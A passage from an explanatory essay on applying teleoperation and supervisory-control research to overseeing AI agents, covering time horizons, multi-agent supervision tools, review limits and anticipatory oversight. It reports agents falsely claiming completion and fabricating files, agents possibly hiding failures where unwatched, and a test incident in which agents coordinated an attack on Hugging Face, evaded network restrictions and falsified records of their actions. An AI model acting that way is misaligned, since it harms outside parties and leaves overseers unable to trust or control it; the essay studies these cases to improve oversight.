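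*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ · ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

where *T*₅₀ is the 50 percent horizon. If *T*₅₀ is 16 hours, the agent reaches 80 percent on tasks of about 5 hours, 90 percent on tasks of about 2 hours 25 minutes, and 99 percent only on tasks of about 14 minutes.

METR published an 80 percent horizon of about 3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours. The 80 percent horizon is well below Ord's 5 hours. However, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) describes the January 2026 version of the task set, in which only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer.

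Errors in the human times could account for the whole gap. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that correcting these errors might lower the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by about 20 percent, but stresses that both figures are very uncertain. These corrections would change 16 hours and 3 hours to 11.2 and 3.6 hours, and the ratio between them would be almost exactly what Ord's model predicts.

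The 99 percent figure is even less certain, because METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), says that the data are too limited to measure very high success rates such as 95 percent. The estimate depends on the shape of the assumed curve:

| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's constant failure rate, with *T*₅₀ = 16 hours | 5 hours | 14 minutes |
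| METR's logistic curve, fitted to 16 and 3 hours | 3 hours | 4 minutes |
| Weibull curve, fitted to 16 and 3 hours | 3 hours | 2 minutes |

The Weibull curve is a standard extension of Ord's model that lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task. Hamilton (2026) also points out that even the best systems make occasional random errors on easy tasks, which the logistic curve does not account for. If 2 percent of runs fail at random whatever the task, a system cannot reach 99 percent reliability on any task, however short.

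Horizons also vary with the type of work. METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to use a computer by looking at the screen. If that ratio held, a 16-hour horizon on software tasks would shrink to about 10 to 24 minutes for an agent clicking through a supplier's website.

### Whether agents fail early or late

An owner should check an agent early and then less often if its risk of failure falls as a task goes on, but increasingly often if the risk rises. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew his assumption of constant risk because Hamilton's Weibull fits to METR's data appeared to show the risk falling.

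But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, as Ord had noted in 2025. Suppose the risk is constant within every task but much higher in some than in others. Agents fail many of the hard tasks even at short lengths, so the success rate drops quickly at first. The longer tasks that agents complete are mostly easy ones, so the rate then levels off and the risk appears to fall.

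Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curves alone cannot separate these explanations and proposes using repeated runs. If the risk is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. In METR's data, succeeding twice was generally more likely. For the five leading models in an older version of the data, Zhao rejects a constant or falling average risk. In the newer version, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The method also assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one, which cannot be checked with these data. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also concludes that the failure rate rises. In one of its tests, success collapsed within as few as 16 self-directed steps.

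The direction of the risk is therefore unsettled, but repeated runs show that outcomes depend heavily on the task. Zhao cites a finding that 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, when two agents with the same model tried the same task, one succeeded and the other failed in only 19 percent of pairs. The owner may therefore learn more from testing an agent a few times on a particular kind of job than from its average horizon.

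### Supervising several agents

For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 14 people at their research organisation who often ran several coding agents at once. Most worked with two to four sessions, most commonly three. Their maximums were generally between three and eight, though one person sent small, separate jobs to 20 cloud sessions. They usually started a second agent to fill the time spent waiting for the first. They often noticed late that an agent had finished, hit an error or asked a question, which adds to waiting time, as unnoticed problems did in Cummings and Mitchell's aircraft study.

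ParallelPilot is a program that runs alongside a developer's existing tools and has three parts:

- The planning screen shows which tasks depend on each other or would change the same file, and proposes which agent should do what and in what order.
- The logger saves each session and summarises it at several levels of detail.
- The dashboard shows what each agent is doing and flags any that has finished, stopped making progress or needs an answer.

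Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running several agents, tested ParallelPilot. Each spent up to 20 minutes on six small programming jobs with it and up to 20 minutes on six others with ordinary coding agents. The researchers varied the order and matched the two projects for difficulty.

| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
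| Jobs completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the last two. Participants knew sooner that an agent needed them, but did not feel better able to correct it. Some said they had lost touch with the details because they no longer had to work out what each agent was doing. In the terms used for robots, ParallelPilot probably reduced waiting time and the effort of choosing an agent, but it did not clearly help participants understand the work.

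Participants also did not have to review the code, which is the slowest step in supervision. The researchers confirmed that each completed job had produced a change, but did not measure how well people verified it. The 63 percent gain in speed therefore applies to getting agents to produce code, and might shrink if somebody had to approve every line. Long and colleagues tested the three parts together, so the results do not show which one helped most.

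The peak of 3.25 agents is how many people chose to use for six jobs, not the most they could supervise. No experiment seems to have added coding agents until the quality of the work fell. In *Your parallel Agent limit* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani puts his own limit at three to four agents, from personal experience. For a two-hour session with three agents, he sizes each job so that he can review it in 30 minutes. Reviewing all three jobs takes 90 minutes, which leaves ten minutes per agent for instructions and questions.

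### When review sets the limit

Suppose each of the shop owner's agents works acceptably for 20 minutes on a job, and the owner then needs 15 minutes to review it and give the next instruction. Fan-out is 20/15 + 1 = 2.3. The owner can review at most four jobs an hour, however many agents are running. With three agents, each waits ten minutes of every 45 for review, and adding a fourth raises the wait to 25 minutes of every hour.

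| Change | Run time | Review time | Fan-out | Most work reviewed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 min | 15 min | 2.3 | 4 jobs |
| Agent works twice as fast | 10 min | 15 min | 1.7 | 4 jobs |
| Each job is four times as large | 80 min | 60 min | 2.3 | Equivalent of 4 jobs |
| Review takes half as long | 20 min | 7.5 min | 3.7 | 8 jobs |

A faster agent lowers fan-out because it needs attention again sooner. Larger jobs that quadruple the agent's neglect tolerance leave fan-out unchanged if review time also quadruples. Only quicker review increases the amount of work the owner can accept. Good tests or a clear comparison with the plan could shorten review, but skimming would only shift the time to later repairs.

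Reviewing code can limit fan-out even more. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. If an agent writes 160 lines a minute and a person reads 32, each minute of writing takes five minutes to read, and fan-out is only 1.2. The ratio is usually less extreme because real agents also spend time reading files and running tests.

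### Long average runs and rare failures

An agent can have a long neglect tolerance on average and still be too dangerous to leave alone. Suppose an agent works unattended for an average of 40 minutes, and its work is acceptable in 95 percent of runs. In one run out of 1,000, it deletes customer records that have no backup. These deletions barely change either figure, but if the owner starts 20 runs a day for 250 days a year, they will happen about five times a year.

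METR's time horizon doesn't account for the severity of failures either, because it counts a failed test and a deleted database equally. Anthropic's February study estimated that 0.8 percent of the tool calls made by agents on its public service were irreversible. At that rate, a run of 100 calls would contain almost one irreversible call on average, although such calls are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work.

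Anyone who publishes a figure for unattended work should therefore report two numbers for each kind of task: how long the agent can work before quality falls below a stated standard, and how often a run causes serious harm. For serious harm, they should report both the count and an upper limit on the true rate. If none of 600 runs caused serious harm, the upper limit at the 95 percent confidence level is still about one in 200. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without serious harm.

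The owner can use the first number to decide how often to check the agent's work and the second to decide what the agent may do without approval. If an agent reliably edits a test copy for 40 minutes, the owner could leave it alone for that long, while the software still blocks it from deleting customer records.

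## What teleoperation assumes about the machine and whether AI agents fit

Teleoperation researchers could usually assume five things about their machines: an arm stays where the operator leaves it, the operator can see whether the job is done, the sensors report what happened, the machine keeps to its assigned task, and a mistake damages only what is nearby. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that Sheridan's framework suits "cyberphysical systems with clear ground truth", meaning machines whose physical results people can check. The five assumptions sometimes failed for robots too, and they sometimes hold for AI agents.

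### The machine stays still while the operator waits

Move-and-wait depends on the arm staying at rest during the wait. Black's operators struggled to keep their hands still. An agent waiting for approval can meet this condition better, because software can hold the agent at the same point for a week.

The agent's surroundings keep changing. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each hour that something the agent relied on, such as a supplier's price, goes out of date. If the shop owner leaves a request overnight for 15 hours, there is a 26 percent chance that the facts behind it have changed. Undersea vehicles have a similar problem, because a current can move them while the operator waits. The remedy in both cases is to check again just before acting.

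Many agents do not wait. Baum and colleagues describe a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group, drafting replies, arranging meetings and declining requests. They argue that approving each action would defeat the purpose of delegating. At 40 messages an hour and 20 seconds per approval, the head of the group would spend only 13 minutes of each hour on approvals, but an interruption every 90 seconds would leave her little chance to do anything else. The assumption that the machine waits fails here because of how she wants to use the agent, but she can still have it wait for the few messages that matter most.

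### The task has a visible right answer

Black's operators could see whether a peg was in its hole, and some agent work is almost as easy to check. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes software as unusually easy to check because programs can test the output and errors surface quickly. Checking legal work takes a qualified person's judgement, and a long-term plan has no correct version to compare it with.

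Even software is harder to judge than a physical task such as inserting a peg. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that tests can check changes to a complex program, but that watching the changes live is not meaningful oversight, because even the program's developers often do not understand what the changes will do.

A pattern of actions can be wrong even when each action looks right. In another part of the secretary example, the agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but the refusals fall disproportionately on students asking for supervision. Suppose students send a quarter of all requests but receive 15 of the week's 30 refusals. If refusals were unrelated to the sender, students would receive 15 or more of them in only about one week in 360. The group's head would probably miss the problem when approving refusals one at a time, but would see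 it in a count by type of sender.

Supervisory control has also long included work without a single right answer. Scientists decide which rock a Mars rover should examine, and the rover handles the drive, which is easier to check. An agent's owner can divide work in the same way. Software can confirm that an apology to a customer gives the right order number and refund, but a person has to read it to judge whether it is tactful, because no test can establish that.

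### The machine reports its state faithfully

Robots can mislead their operators too, as SUPERMAN's "VALVE OPEN" message and Opportunity's spinning wheels showed. An agent adds another source of error because a language model writes the report, which can be false even when every tool has returned the correct result.

Baum and colleagues cite a live test by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported that tasks were complete when the system's state showed otherwise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite further research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. An agent's stated reasoning may also differ from what led to its action. These findings show that false reports occur, but not how common they are in ordinary work.

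Independent measurement helps with agents as it does with valves. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest giving an agent an impossible task, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether it admits that it cannot comply. If it does so in all of 20 tests, its true rate of false reports on such tasks could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

A sensor is no more likely to fail when the operator looks away, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that an AI agent able to predict what its overseer will ignore could confine its failures to that work. If so, a fixed schedule of checks would make the agent look more reliable than it is. Unannounced checks of randomly chosen work would be harder to predict.

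### The machine keeps to its task

SUPERMAN carried out the commands its operator had stored. Later robots had more freedom (Robonaut could choose its grip), but only within limits engineers had programmed. An AI agent can invent a method nobody considered. This is useful when the shop owner does not know which file contains a fault, but it also means no list of forbidden actions will be complete.

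Agents can stray far from their tasks, as they did in July 2026 when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

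The agents were trying to get a passing score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents looking for solutions online, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents rarely gave up, and many that already had the required answer kept trying to get past a further check that OpenAI's version of the test did not contain.

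The incident also bears on whether agents report their actions faithfully. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The cases METR found were small trials, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people. Still, a record that an agent can alter is not an independent measurement of what the agent did.

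Supervision failed as well. An OpenAI team had noticed messages between agents in late May, but the people who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant those messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the agents' activity came on 19 July, more than a week after the attack began.

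The case is weak evidence of how often ordinary agents leave their tasks, because the model mainly responsible was for internal research only and had been told to break into software as part of the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also states that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. That is the company's own assessment, and an attack can be detected too late to stop it.

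SUPERMAN's bolt program stopped and treated crossed threads as a failure, so it had an acceptable way to end a task it had not solved. This suggests that an AI agent needs one too. The shop owner could tell the agent to report when it cannot find the fault, and whoever trains or scores agents could give credit for an accurate report of failure.

### Errors stay local

A remote arm usually damages only what it can reach, and SUPERMAN's fuses limited the force at each joint, whereas an AI agent can send one email containing a mistake to every customer. Reid and colleagues discuss agents that deal with other organisations' agents, where a failure may arise from the interaction and no single organisation has the means to correct it. They contrast this with a system in which one organisation controls every agent and can change all of it.

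Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose 20 agents each handle a similar job every day, and each has a 5 percent chance of getting it wrong. On average, one job a day goes wrong, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, all 20 agents are extremely unlikely to fail on the same day. But if every error comes from a shared misreading of the instructions, all 20 will fail on one day in 20, and an owner who can repair one bad job a day may be unable to repair 20 at once.

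Robot errors could also cause harm far away, for example when a missile battery misidentifies an aircraft. In some ways software is easier to contain, because the owner can run an agent in an isolated copy of the system. But OpenAI's test agents got around the restrictions it had placed on their internet access. Containment therefore needs its own tests and monitoring, especially for agents that are good at finding security weaknesses.

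### Setting the terms beforehand

Baum and colleagues respond to these difficulties by moving most of the supervisor's work to before and after the run. They call this anticipatory oversight. Before the agent starts, the person responsible for it writes what they call a normative agenda, with four kinds of content:

- what the agent is trying to achieve, and which aims take priority
- what it may and may not do, including the tools and data it may use
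- values and commitments to consider when the rules do not settle a case
- conditions under which it must hand a decision back to a person

The secretary agent's agenda could permit it to decline unfamiliar journalists, state that supervising students is a central duty, and require it to ask before sending anyone an unpublished paper. Software would enforce the limits where it could. The group's head would later review the agent's decisions as a whole, notice that it had declined students, and revise the agenda.

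This mainly changes the relative weight of Sheridan's five tasks. Planning and teaching come first, and learning comes afterwards. The human still monitors and intervenes in cases that meet the conditions for handing work back to the human. The KAIST and Microsoft studies found developers already working roughly this way, but neither tested whether it prevents errors. Baum and colleagues' proposal is also untested, since they offer a philosophical argument.

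Baum and colleagues identify four ways the arrangement can fail. The person may write a poor agenda, the software may be unable to represent it, the agent may not follow it, or nobody may inspect the results properly. The person in charge is responsible for the first, the company that provides the system is responsible for the next two, and either may be responsible for the last. Baum and colleagues also distinguish having to answer for a harm from being to blame for it. The group's head would owe a neglected student an explanation even if the head could not have foreseen the problem.

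Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an agenda takes time to maintain and that a well-kept one could create an illusion of control. They conclude that an organisation should postpone a high-risk use if it cannot make this kind of oversight work. The method also depends on reliable records, so it is weakest where an agent's reports are false. Inspection cannot repair an irreversible action, so such actions have to be among the conditions for handing back control.

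### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because present tools damage the attention and judgement that oversight requires. An agent produces long, dense records faster than people can read them, then interrupts with repeated approval requests. People respond by checking less carefully, and they lose skill through lack of practice, as Bainbridge warned.

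Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible effect on future models. If developers treat approval as a sign of good work, a tired person who accepts a fluent plan teaches the model to write more like it. The plans become easier to approve, which further reduces checking. This could happen without anyone intending it, but they present it as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

Their evidence includes research on vigilance and automation, developers' accounts of how tedious reviewing is, and studies linking AI use with less critical thinking. One study measured weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. Much of this research is about chatbots or other kinds of automation, so it makes the argument plausible but doesn't measure how supervising agents changes a person over months. The evidence for careless approval is stronger, because Anthropic's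 testers missed dangerous commands in an actual approval task.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies:

- Add useful friction, for example by having people record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- Ask for fewer decisions, group related actions, and let software check whatever needs no judgement.
- Measure the quality of review, for example by planting known errors and counting how many people catch.
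- Train people to evaluate AI output, and have them regularly do the work without AI.
- Schedule breaks, rotate tasks and share long periods of oversight.
- Choose reviewers who have the necessary expertise and do not benefit from approving the work.

Planted errors give the most direct evidence because they show whether the reviewer notices anything. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measurements could become workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For instance, if an employer rewards long review times, reviewers can leave requests open. Separating roles is also impractical for the shop owner, who is both the user and the only reviewer.

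Supervisory control has always involved withdrawing from moment-to-moment work, so the idea that people are being pushed out of the loop needs some qualification. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) quotes Sheridan's definition, in which both commands and feedback are intermittent. By this definition, a developer who does not read every tool call is doing what a supervisor normally does.

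Sheridan's theory allows supervisors to withdraw from individual steps, but they must still understand the work well enough to judge the result, detect a failure and intervene. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can keep this ability. Tsamados and colleagues add that organisations may respond to its loss with more automation, because the operators can no longer intervene well.

A year-long experiment could help settle how serious the problem is. One group of developers would supervise agents all week, another would spend one day a week programming without them, and researchers would compare how many planted errors each group caught. Mitchell and colleagues expect objectors to argue that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate search results before acting on them, but have to authorise an agent's actions while its plan is under way.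 That difference is real, but only a long-term study can show whether people adapt enough.

### Control, teaming and oversight afterwards

Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the same words. Manheim and Homewood use "control" for practical measures taken before or during operation, and "oversight" for review afterwards or for policy and governance. In their terms, a spending limit and an approval are control, and reading yesterday's log is oversight. Reading the log can reveal a problem, but a control is needed to prevent the next one. The limits in a normative agenda would also be control, although Baum and colleagues call the whole approach oversight.

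Tsamados and colleagues favour human-machine teaming, in which control comes from the person and the system working together instead of from supervision alone. They argue that a fixed division of tasks suits modern AI poorly because people direct it in conversation, intervene often and encounter situations nobody planned for.

The three arrangements suit different agent uses. Supervisory control fits the postcode repair, because the owner can state the goal, limit the files and test the result. Teaming is better for designing a new home page, where the owner discovers what they want by reacting to drafts. Retrospective oversight fits labelling thousands of customer messages, as long as wrong labels are easy to correct and somebody reviews a sample. It would be a poor choice for large refunds, which need a limit or an approval first.

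One agent may need all three in a day. Teaming requires the person's attention throughout, so it loses much of the time that delegation would save. No experiment described here compared the three on the same work, so these pairings are based on the definitions rather than measured results.

### Which teleoperation results survive

| If this assumption fails | What no longer carries over | What still applies |
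|---|---|---|
| The machine and its surroundings stay still | The error in move-and-wait shrinks with every move | Each wait adds time, and the person needs enough time to intervene |
| The task has a visible right answer | A guarded move can test for success | Limits on time and cost, and the limit that review places on fan-out |
| The machine reports faithfully | The latest report shows when to look again | Independent measurements, and previews computed outside the agent |
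| The machine keeps to its task | The planned moves show what could go wrong | Outside protection, and an acceptable way to fail |
| Errors stay local | Averages for one machine predict the risk of a team | A separate stop before an irreversible action |

The owner can restore some of these assumptions by choosing where the agent works. The web-shop agent repairs the order form in a separate copy, where nothing else changes while it works. The list of addresses provides the right answers, and software outside the agent's control runs the tests. File permissions limit what the agent can alter, and no customer sees its mistakes. The robot results therefore apply fairly directly to this job.

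Customers are placing orders while the agent installs the repair on the live site, and an error reaches them at once. Two of the assumptions fail together at this step, so the owner has more reason to require an approval here than at any earlier one.
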